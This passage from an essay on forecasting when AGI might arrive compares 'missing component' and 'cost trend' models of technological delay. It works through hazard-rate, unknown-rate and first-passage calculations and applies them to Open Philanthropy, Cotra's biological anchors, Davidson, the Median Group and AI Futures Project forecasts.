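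The recent mathematical results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can take models well beyond problems with known solutions, but weaker evidence about work whose answers are hard to check.

### Moving the ceiling

In the debate, Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence for AI progress to stop at around the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that models learn from human writing, so their progress could easily stop there. Demski agreed and argued instead that each new training method raises the limit.

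A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Developers then began to train models on people's ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to the quality that people can recognise, even if they couldn't have produced it. ChatGPT introduced this method to the public in November 2022. In September 2024, reasoning models introduced the public to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs no human judge. Demski thinks two such changes in a few years make more of them likely.

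Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies extending this pattern to truly creative work. He accepted that models can do more tasks every year, but said this doesn't show they are acquiring the ability to form ideas for themselves. In his view, a child works out the concept of a chair largely alone and then learns the word for it, while a language model gets both from people.

They also disagreed about data. Demski conceded that models need far more examples than people do, but doubted that this is a fundamental limit. His main evidence was the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants reached about the level of GPT-2 by changing the network's design and repeating the data more often. This shows that developers can reduce the need for data without abandoning the transformer. But GPT-2 is far less capable than an adult, so the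 contest doesn't show that the same changes would close the whole gap.

An audience member also objected that if Demski can suggest a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen names, perhaps he should expect further weaknesses that nobody has named yet. Demski answered that AI developers can keep trying until something works, since they lose only time and money when an experiment fails. That is a good reason to expect eventual success, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long that will take.

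The number of missing components is also easy to overestimate. Large models trained to predict text acquired grammar, word meaning, logical inference and knowledge of the world together, whereas a researcher in 2015 might have thought that a program like ChatGPT would need a separate breakthrough in each. Continual learning, world models and creativity could be similarly connected.

Part of the dispute depends on what counts as incremental. If reasoning models were a breakthrough, sceptics were right that scale alone was not enough, but the breakthrough came quickly. If they were an incremental improvement, incremental work can do more than sceptics expected. Either way, their success weakens the missing-component argument for expecting a long wait.

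### What researchers say in surveys

Most researchers in two surveys did not expect scale to be enough. The NLP Community Metasurvey (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) polled 480 researchers in natural language processing in the months before ChatGPT's release. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. The respondents had guessed that 47% would agree.

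In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Neither survey measured how long respondents expected AGI to take. Someone who thinks AGI needs one small change to the transformer and someone who thinks it needs a century of neuroscience could both have answered "unlikely". The AAAI question also didn't define "current AI approaches", and reasoning models were only a few months old at the time. The respondents were volunteers, and academics may see less of the latest systems than researchers at AI companies do.

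Opinions have also moved since then. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes widespread scepticism about short timelines during 2025, followed in early 2026 by many experts predicting that AI would soon begin to improve itself very rapidly. One person's opinion can be unstable too. Demski says that his median estimate puts superintelligence decades away after he has talked to Benson-Tilsen, but only a few years away after he has talked to Kokotajlo.

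### Counting past breakthroughs

Even if AI lacks a component, researchers might find it soon. Newman argued that AGI needs several more breakthroughs as large as the transformer or reasoning models. One arrives every few years in his slow scenario, while his fast scenario requires at least one a year.

A reader replied that if reasoning models count as a breakthrough, AI researchers had already made about seven breakthroughs in ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists fewer for the same period.

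| Advance | What it does | Date given by Newman's reader | Date in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | Trains networks with many layers | Not listed | 2010 |
| Skip connections | Let signals bypass layers | About 2015 | Not listed |
| Scaling hypothesis | Predicts that larger models will keep improving | 2016–20 | Not listed |
| Transformer | Lets each token draw directly on earlier ones | 2017 | 2017 |
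| Learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings | About 2017 | 2022 |
| Chain of thought | Has a model write out its steps | 2022 | 2024 |
| Large mixture-of-experts models | Use part of the network for each token | 2023–24 | Not listed |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Strengthens steps that lead to correct answers | 2024 | Not listed separately |

The reader's list has one breakthrough every 1.4 years on average, while the essay's list has four in the 16 years to 2026. If AGI needed three more breakthroughs, they would take about four years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. The lists' dates for learning from human feedback also differ by five years, apparently because one uses the date of the research and the other the date of the first popular product. Newman didn't defend his own estimate and said he hoped somebody would attempt a more rigorous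 one.

The essay estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years will typically last about *a* more. In the form that fits the essay's figures, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so this method gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as that within about five years. The essay concludes that a sceptic who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

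That conclusion is fair, but the essay covers only the early half of the distribution. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as large as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as large as deep learning. According to the essay, the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI itself will soon contribute. The next large advance also might not be the one AGI needs. For example, reasoning models are on both lists, but many sceptics think they left the main problem unsolved.

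*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also argues that a new method would become useful faster than the transformer did. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger models, but they already have the compute to train a new kind of model at full size. The essay predicts that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already knew about, and progress would then continue from where it had stopped.

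This assumes that one of the known alternatives would work. Large budgets make it easier to notice methods whose advantage grows with compute, but they can't help with an idea nobody has proposed.

Pessimism about language models doesn't imply a long timeline. Ruthenis guessed in 2025 that the remaining insights were few and would take roughly five to 15 years. That range overlaps with many forecasts from people who think today's methods are enough.

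### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment that helps separate the two models. He asked readers to imagine that AI developers in 2020 had a trillion times as much compute as they did (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs), but only the ideas of 2020, and to consider how likely it is that they could have built transformative AI.

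GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of that year, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a comparable project would have had about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo suggested that developers could use that much computation to train a vastly larger version of GPT-3, train one network on a huge collection of video games, simulate a brain in detail, or imitate evolution by letting artificial creatures compete for many generations. He thought it very likely that at least one of these projects would succeed.

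Someone who agrees thinks that enough compute could replace any missing idea, and must then estimate where the viability threshold lies along those 12 orders of magnitude. Suppose they give an 80% chance of success and spread it evenly across them. That puts 40% on the first six orders of magnitude, which developers would cover in about ten years if training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year. Someone who thinks even a trillion times more compute would probably fail holds a strong form of the missing-component model, and trends in compute should have little effect on their forecast.

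A yes is harder to interpret than a no. Benson-Tilsen thinks evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence through an enormous search, so he could consistently believe that a large enough simulation would find them again. Compute would still not be a realistic substitute for the ideas, because no developer could have come close to affording a trillion times the compute of 2020.

A more useful question is how much additional compute AGI needs with the methods of 2026. If the answer is a factor of 100, developers may only have to wait for their budgets to grow and computing to get cheaper. If it is a factor of ten billion, scaling up a $1 billion training run by that much would cost about 100,000 times the world's annual output at today's prices. Anyone who gives the second answer thinks AI lacks a component, even if they believe enough compute would work in principle.

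## The shape of a forecast under each model

Two forecasters can agree that a technology has an even chance of arriving within ten years but disagree about how early or late it could arrive. One might think it could easily come next year or take half a century, while the other is nearly sure it will take between five and 20 years. Forecasters often disagree in this way because they have different views of what is holding the technology back. Researchers might find a missing component at any time, but if the obstacle is cost, the cost has to fall some way before the technology becomes practical.

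A technology might need one discovery that comes at a known rate, one that comes at an unknown rate, two discoveries in succession, or a fall in cost to a known level. The median wait can be ten years in all four cases, but the chance of an early or late arrival differs greatly among them. A forecaster should also draw different conclusions in each case if several years pass without the technology arriving.

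### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. Forecasters usually express it per year. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that the wait lasts longer than *t* years, and *h*(*t*) the hazard rate at that point. In each short interval, a fraction *h*(*t*) d*t* of the remaining cases arrive, so *S* shrinks by that fraction. Adding up the intervals gives

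*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*)

A forecaster can therefore start from a view about the hazard rate and calculate the distribution of arrival dates, or do the reverse. Starting from the hazard rate is often easier, because people may have an opinion on whether a technology is getting closer even if they have none on its chance of arriving before 2040.

### Waiting for one discovery

Suppose that researchers have the same chance of finding a missing component in every short interval. The hazard rate is then a constant, *λ*, and the formula becomes

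*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

This is the exponential distribution. For a median of ten years, *λ* is ln 2 / 10, or about 6.9% a year, and *S*(*t*) simplifies to 2^(−*t*/10). The chance of arrival within five years is 29%, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years is 25%. The first year is the most likely single year for the discovery, because the discovery can come in a later year only if the search has failed in every year before it.

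A constant hazard rate implies that researchers neither get closer to the discovery nor run out of things to try. If they worked steadily through a fixed list of candidates, one of which was bound to succeed, the hazard rate would rise as the list got shorter. If the list took 20 years to finish, the median wait would still be ten years, but the hazard rate would rise from 5% a year at the start to 10% after ten years and 20% after 15. No wait would last more than 20 years. Edison's search for a working light bulb may have been somewhat like this, but researchers looking for an idea that nobody can yet describe have no such list to work through.

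### When nobody knows the rate

A forecaster rarely knows how hard a discovery is. She might think that the rate could be 30% a year or 1%, and she has to average over the possibilities. Suppose that her belief about *λ* has the density 10e^(−10*λ*), which has a mean of 10% a year but allows for much lower and higher rates. Averaging the exponential distribution over this belief gives

*S*(*t*) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−*λt*) · 10e^(−10*λ*) d*λ* = 10 / (10 + *t*)

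The median is again ten years, but the chance of arrival within five years and the chance of waiting more than 20 years are now both 33%. Both are higher than before because the easy versions of the problem produce early arrivals and the hard versions produce late ones. The late tail is heavy enough to make the average wait infinite, so only medians are useful here.

After *t* years of failure, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate is 1/(10 + *t*), which falls from 10% a year at the start to 5% after ten years and 3.3% after 20. The estimate falls because each year of failure makes the high rates less believable, not because the discovery becomes harder.

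Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used a version of this model in a report on when AGI might arrive. The model treats research as a series of trials, such as years, each with the same unknown chance of success. If *β* is the median number of trials needed to succeed, the chance that trial *n* is the first success is about *β*/(*β* + *n*)². Setting *β* to 10 and adding up these chances gives the curve above.

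The report also allows for forecasters who revise their first guess more or less quickly. In the continuous version, their survival curve is

*S*(*t*) = (*B*/(*B* + *t*))^*v*

where *v* is larger for a forecaster who is more confident about the rate, and *B* sets the median. With a ten-year median and *v* = 2, the chances are 31% within five years and 30% beyond 20, close to the known-rate figures. With *v* = 0.5, they are 37% and 38%. Open Philanthropy prefers values between 0.5 and 1 for AGI, so the uncertainty about the rate matters a good deal.

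The starting guess matters even more. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance, gives the first trial even odds of success. If each year of research counts as a trial, the rule gives a 91% chance of success within ten years of starting, which is absurd for an ambitious project. Open Philanthropy instead bases the chance of success in the first year on how long other ambitious research efforts took, and describes its evidence for this as fairly weak.

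### Needing two discoveries

If a technology needs two components, and researchers can start looking for one only after they have found the other, an early arrival becomes less likely. Suppose that each search has a constant hazard rate *r*. The technology is still missing after *t* years if researchers have made no discoveries, which has a chance of e^(−*rt*), or exactly one, which has a chance of *rt* · e^(−*rt*). Therefore

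*S*(*t*) = (1 + *rt*) e^(−*rt*)

For the median wait to be ten years, *r* must be about 16.8% a year, so each component takes six years to find on average. The technology then has a 21% chance of arriving within five years and a 15% chance of taking more than 20. Both chances are lower than for a single discovery, because a quick search often offsets a slow one.

Searching for the two components at the same time rather than one after the other makes little difference. If the searches run together, and the discovery rates keep the median wait at ten years, 21% of waits end within five years and 16% last more than 20. The number of components matters more. With five discoveries in succession and the same median, only 9% of waits end within five years and 4% last more than 20. A long series of unpredictable discoveries can therefore produce a fairly predictable date, just as many small improvements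 gave solar panels a steady decline in cost.

The narrower forecast depends almost entirely on the two discoveries being independent. If both searches share one unknown rate, perhaps because the whole field is either productive or not, difficulty finding one component is evidence that the other will be hard to find too. Averaging over the rate as before, and resetting the median to ten years, gives a 30% chance of arrival within five years and a 31% chance of a wait of more than 20 years. These chances are almost the same as for one discovery at an unknown rate.

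Open Philanthropy gives an extreme example of the same problem. Suppose a technology needs 1,000 independent steps, and researchers have completed 997 but failed at the other three for 64 years. By Laplace's rule, each remaining step has about a one-in-five chance of success in the next 16 years, so the chance of completing all three is below 1%. The 997 successes don't change this estimate because the model treats the steps as independent, although a sensible person would surely find them somewhat encouraging.

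### A noisy trend and a known threshold

When cost is the obstacle, the forecaster needs three numbers. The log gap, *a*, is the logarithm of the ratio of today's cost to the viability threshold. The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. The noise, *σ*, is the typical size of the yearly shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's comparison of solar modules with a rival at a third of their price, *a* is ln 3, or about 1.1, *μ* is 0.10 and *σ* is 0.15. Without noise, the cost would reach the threshold in *a*/*μ* years, which is 11 years in this case.

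With noise, the cost could get there early or late. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the total shock after *t* years has a standard deviation of *σ*√*t*. The chance that the cost is below the threshold on a particular date is therefore

Φ((*μt* − *a*)/(*σ*√*t*))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is less than *z*. This gives 4% after five years, 42% after ten and 91% after 20.

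Farmer and Lafond calculated a chance of this kind, with an allowance for correlated shocks and an imperfectly known trend. But it leaves out cases in which the cost fell below the threshold and then rose again before the date in question. The date on which a noisy trend first reaches a given level is its first-passage time, and the chance that it has come by year *t* is

*F*(*t*) = Φ((*μt* − *a*)/(*σ*√*t*)) + e^(2*μa*/*σ*²) · Φ(−(*μt* + *a*)/(*σ*√*t*))

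The second term is the chance that the cost has already crossed the threshold and gone back above it. Without drift, a cost that has just reached the threshold is as likely to be above it later as below it, so the two terms are equal. A downward drift makes a return above the threshold less likely, and the exponential factor adjusts for that.

The second term adds between 1.6 and 8.4 percentage points at the three dates. In total, 5% of waits end within five years, 50% within ten and 94% within 20. The waits follow an inverse Gaussian distribution. Their mean is 11 years, slightly more than the median of ten, because a few waits are very long.

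First passage is the right measure if the cost has to fall below the threshold only once, as when a developer can afford to build a computer program that then exists for good. It is less suitable for a product that people must keep buying, since a brief dip in price might not create a lasting market.

The table gives the results for all four waits. The last column is the median further wait after five years without an arrival.

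| What the technology is waiting for | Arrival within 5 years | Wait of more than 20 years | Hazard rate at the start | Hazard rate after 20 years | Further wait after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, known constant rate | 29% | 25% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 10 years |
| One discovery, unknown rate | 33% | 33% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 15 years |
| Two discoveries in succession | 21% | 15% | 0% | 12.9% | 7.1 years |
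| A noisy trend reaching a known threshold | 5% | 6% | 0% | 23.7% | 5.3 years |

The trend gives by far the narrowest forecast. An arrival in the first year would require a shock about seven times the usual size. The hazard rate climbs to 6% a year after five years and 18% after ten, and eventually levels off at about 22%. It levels off because a technology that is still dormant after 20 years has usually had several years in which its cost fell less than expected, so the cost may still be well above the threshold.

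### Uncertainty about the threshold and the trend

Few forecasters know the gap and the drift as precisely as the table assumes. Suppose the cost needs to fall by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, each equally likely, and the trend is the same as before. The median stays at about ten years, but the chance of arrival within five years rises from 5% to 26%, and the chance of a wait of more than 20 years rises from 6% to 12%. Most of the early arrivals come from the case where the cost needs to fall by a factor of only 1.5, which would take about four years on a smooth trend.

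Uncertainty about the trend has more effect on the late tail. If the threefold gap is certain but the drift is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 15% a year, the median is again about ten years, with an 8% chance of arrival within five years and a 17% chance that it takes more than 20. Because the time needed is the gap divided by the drift, raising the drift from 10% to 15% shortens the wait by less than four years, while lowering it to 5% adds 11.

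The range of the three possible drifts in the example is realistic even for solar modules. The average of 33 yearly changes, each with a typical shock of 15%, has a standard error of 15%/√33, or 2.6 percentage points. The correlation between shocks that Farmer and Lafond found raises this to about 3.6 points. The three drifts have a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

Correlated shocks also make the cost itself swing more widely. Over long periods, the correlation that Farmer and Lafond estimated has roughly the same effect as raising the yearly noise from 0.15 to 0.21. If the gap and drift were known, this would shorten the median wait to just over nine years. About 14% of waits would end within five years, and 10% would last more than 20.

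Nobody knows how much training compute would be enough for AGI, even to within a factor of 1,000, so the forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's beliefs about the threshold, and noise in the trend hardly matters. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere along a range of orders of magnitude, and that developers will cover that range at a steady pace in 20 years, her forecast is the same as for the search through a fixed list. The median is ten years, 25% of the probability falls in the first five, and the hazard rate rises as the remaining range shrinks.

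Open Philanthropy contrasts this approach with the unknown-rate model, in which each further 1% increase in compute becomes less likely to succeed after repeated failures. Both models allow for deep uncertainty about how much compute is enough. But when a larger system fails, a forecaster who trusts the top of her range concludes that success is closer, while one with no upper limit in mind concludes that the problem is probably harder than she thought. Whether some level of compute would almost certainly be enough is therefore an important part of any forecast based on a threshold.

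### Slower growth in inputs

The calculations so far assume that conditions stay the same from year to year, but research and cost reduction both depend on effort continuing to grow. Open Philanthropy models this by changing what counts as a trial. In its preferred version, a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years to date, and each trial has the same unknown chance of success. It bases this on economic evidence that exponentially growing numbers of researchers have produced roughly steady rates of progress.

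On this assumption, the hazard rate is proportional to the growth rate of total effort. A field whose total effort grows by 10% a year goes through the same number of trials each year. If the field's workforce then stops growing, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. A century of level effort would increase the total elevenfold, which would produce only as many trials as 24 years of the earlier growth (ln 11 / 0.10 ≈ 24). In the constant-rate model, the search would then have a 19% chance of still being under way at the end of that century, compared with about 0.1% if effort had kept growing.

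The same thing happens to a cost that follows Wright's law, where halving the growth rate of cumulative output also halves the drift.

Suppose that input growth halves after ten years, so that each later year brings half as much progress, and, for simplicity, that the noise in the trend also builds up half as fast. The medians don't change, because half of the arrivals come before the slowdown. But the first 20 years now bring only 15 years' worth of progress. The chance of a wait of more than 20 years rises from 25% to 35% for one discovery at a known rate, from 33% to 40% for one at an unknown rate, and from 15% to 28% for two discoveries. For the trend, it triples from 6% to 18%. The trend is the most sensitive because so many of its arrivals would otherwise have come between the tenth and twentieth years.

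A slowdown in AI inputs could be much more severe than this. The compute used for notable models has been growing 4.1-fold a year, partly because developers keep spending more on it. Open Philanthropy tentatively assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, or about 1.33-fold a year. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as its price fell, and its annual growth on a logarithmic scale would be about a fifth of what it was. If such a slowdown began after ten years, the chance of waiting more than 20 years would be 34% in the trend model and 44% in the constant-rate model.

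The size of this effect depends on the assumption that equal percentage increases are equally useful. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success regardless of earlier research, the hazard rate in a field with a constant workforce would stay constant instead of falling. Open Philanthropy rejects that version because, with a growing workforce, it concentrates the probability in a fairly narrow range of dates. Even after 1,000 years of failure, it would still give the next researcher-year the same chance of success.

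### Years without an arrival

If five years pass and the technology hasn't arrived, how a forecaster should update depends on her model. If it needs one discovery with a known constant rate, the median further wait is still ten years, because the failure doesn't change the rate. If the rate is unknown, the median further wait rises to 15 years, since five years of failure suggest that the problem is hard. It falls to 7.1 years if the technology needs two discoveries, and to 5.3 if it depends on the trend in costs.

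In the two-discovery model, the wait gets shorter because researchers may already have found one component. After five years without the technology, there is a 46% chance that they have. The median further wait is 4.1 years if they have found one and still ten years if they haven't, so a forecaster who can check would do much better than one who only knows that the finished technology has not appeared.

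She can also look at the cost. If it has fallen on schedule for five years, the log gap is down to 0.6 and the median further wait is about five years. If it hasn't fallen at all but she still trusts the old trend, the median wait is ten years again. Once she knows the current cost, the number of years without an arrival matters in this model only as evidence about the drift.

When the rate of discovery is unknown, how much a forecaster should learn from failure depends on her first guess. Open Philanthropy points out that if 100 failures lower the estimated chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it takes another 200 to lower it to 1 in 400. A forecaster who expected a long search from the start therefore has little reason to be discouraged by a few decades without success.

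The unknown-rate model also explains the weakness of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applied to advances in AI. In this model, the median further wait is *β* plus the number of years already spent. Lindy's law counts only the years already spent, so it is accurate only when that number is much larger than *β*. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a month-old building, which nobody should expect to come down a month later, because most buildings last much longer. A forecaster should likewise consider how long research problems of a given kind usually take before applying the rule to one.

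Years without success are also evidence only if somebody was trying. A few years of failing to make clear enough glass after Kao and Hockham's paper would have been more informative than all the centuries of glassmaking before it. Open Philanthropy's model uses the date serious work began as one of its main inputs, and a later date removes most of the pessimism that comes from past failure.

### Combining the models

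A forecaster who doesn't know whether a technology is waiting for a discovery or for a lower cost can give some weight to each model. She should then shift the weight towards whichever model made the observed wait more likely. If she starts with a weight *w* on the trend, her weight on it after *t* years without an arrival is

*w* · *S*₁(*t*) / (*w* · *S*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*) · *S*₂(*t*))

where *S*₁ is the survival curve for the trend and *S*₂ is the curve for the discovery. This is Bayes' theorem. The table starts from even odds between the noisy trend and one discovery at a known constant rate, each with a median of ten years.

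| Years without an arrival | Weight on the trend | Combined hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 57% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 10.0% |
| 30 | 4% | 7.6% |

Five years without an arrival slightly favour the trend model, because an arrival that early would probably have been a lucky discovery. After ten years the odds are even again. By year 20 the trend model has only an 18% weight, since a wait that long had a 6% chance under the trend model and a 25% chance under the discovery model. The combined hazard rate therefore rises for about the first decade, as the expected crossing date approaches, and falls once that date is well past.

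She has to keep adjusting the weights to avoid contradicting herself. Averaging the two complete forecasts gives a 15% chance that the wait will exceed 20 years, but averaging the two hazard rates with equal weights every year gives 12%. Open Philanthropy uses a similar example to show that someone who bet according to fixed weights could accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money.

She can likewise assign a weight to the possibility that the technology will never work, and the history of perpetual motion machines is a reason to do so. Suppose she starts with a 10% weight on impossibility and divides the rest equally between the trend and the discovery. After 20 years without an arrival, the weight on impossibility is 42%. The increase is large because, under both of the other models, the technology would probably have arrived by then. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, an initial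 20% weight on impossibility rises to only 23% after 64 years of failure, because the alternative is a solvable problem with only a 1-in-300 chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in 10, the weight rises to 67%.

The trend model's fall to 18% likewise depends on treating the gap, the drift and the growth in inputs as known. If the drift could be 5%, 10% or 15%, the trend model would still have a weight of 40% after 20 years. If input growth had halved after ten years under both models, its weight would be 34%. Someone who states a trend forecast too precisely will therefore abandon it too quickly when it fails, even if the general idea was right.

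Cost data can provide a sharper test than the number of years. Suppose again that the technology could become viable after a 1.5-fold, threefold or sixfold fall in cost. The cost then falls just over threefold in 11 years, and the technology doesn't arrive. This rules out two of the three possible thresholds, while the constant-rate model gave a 47% chance of a wait this long. A forecaster who started from even odds should now put 42% on the trend model. She can still reasonably believe in it, but only with the sixfold threshold, which the cost should reach in about seven more years. If the technology still doesn't arrive then, she will have ruled out all three thresholds and should conclude that something other than cost is holding it back.

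## Published AI forecasts and the model each assumes

Most published forecasts of AGI assume one of the two models of dormancy, even if the forecasters don't describe them that way. Some estimate how often research produces a decisive discovery, while others project a trend until it reaches a threshold. Tom Davidson has used both approaches. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy treated AGI as a discovery and gave it a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. In 2023 he published a model based on trends in compute, with a median forecast in the early 2040s.

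### Davidson's count of failures

The unknown-rate model of discovery comes from Davidson's 2021 report. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

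In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial and the first has a 1-in-300 chance of success. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. The same method gives higher chances, 8% if the trials are increases in researcher-years and 15% if they are increases in compute, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. For the central estimate in Open Philanthropy's report, he gives each version an initial weight of 30% and gives 10% to AGI being impossible. The result is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

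This method ignores partial success. It counts everything that AI systems learned to do between 2021 and 2026 only as more effort and more years of failure. The calendar-year version, applied at the end of 2026, would put the chance of AGI in the next ten years below 3%. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence, so they don't contradict his later forecast, which has a much earlier median.

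### Counting insights instead of years

The Median Group, a research organisation, also assumes that AGI depends on ideas researchers don't yet have. In its model, AI advances through insights that let a system do more with the same resources. The model estimates the rate of discovery from a list of past insights, and the forecaster has to judge what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found.

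The forecast depends almost entirely on that share. Suppose, as a simplified version of the model, that researchers have found insights at a steady rate for *a* years and now have a share *s* of those they need. The remaining wait is then *a*(1 − *s*)/*s*. If we count from 1956, *a* is about 70, so a forecaster who thinks researchers have half of the insights should expect to wait another 70 years. One who thinks they have 90% should expect about eight years, and one who thinks they have 10%, which may be closer to Benson-Tilsen's view, should expect 630.

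If the forecaster doesn't know what share of the required insights is on the list and treats every share as equally likely, the result is Lindy's law again. A list of insights therefore adds little information beyond the field's age unless she has an independent reason to think the list is nearly complete.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters who follow trends usually ask how much compute AGI needs and when developers will have it. Moravec's comparison of computers with the brain was an early example. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, while in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s.

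Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written at Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the most influential forecast of this kind. Cotra made several guesses at how much training compute transformative AI would need. One was based on a comparison between the model and a human brain, and another on all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. She weighted these guesses, then projected how fast developers' effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it) would grow. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

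Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why that date now looks too late, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures show growth of 10.7-fold. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the range Cotra considered, takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

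About three-quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, came from training methods. Cotra assumed they became about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

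Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, argued that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. Using single values is the same mistake as treating the drift of a solar price forecast as known, and it matters more for AI because nobody had a 33-year record of AI efficiency.

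In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that she had used the only suitable study available. The reader pointed out that when Cotra later shortened her timeline, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that her model could have produced an earlier date, but they don't show why she didn't choose one originally.

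### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, rejected Cotra's whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he didn't trust the anchors and expected some change of method to make the calculation irrelevant. The compute a task needs depends on how a program does it, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to what an algorithm nobody has invented will need. The essay compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but many could in 1920.

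This is a missing-component argument, but Yudkowsky used it to argue for an earlier date. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. AGI could therefore come early either because deep learning led to it sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers found a new method.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the first of these happened, and that reasoning models were too small a change to count as the new method. That is reasonable, but Cotra's error partly supports Yudkowsky. She predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well, and most of her error was in how efficiently developers would use their compute. If Gundlach's experiments are right, much of that efficiency came from the transformer, which already existed in 2020 but became more valuable at larger scales. Yudkowsky was right that methods were the weak part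 of the forecast, though they still seemed to change smoothly enough to measure as a trend.

### AI Futures Project's models

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then reach superintelligence within a single year. In the group's December 2025 model, its forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon for coding tasks to the length they think full automation of coding requires, and no longer use the brain to estimate that threshold. They then allow for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays the date, and for AI speeding up its own development, which brings it forward.

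The group forecasts several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if the alternative were to keep its human software engineers and code without AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes all of a company's human AI researchers obsolete.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so it is the closest to AGI.

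Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

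The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is also disputed. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 puts the date in spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

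The forecasters' third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one person chose the uncertain inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

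### Revisions in both directions

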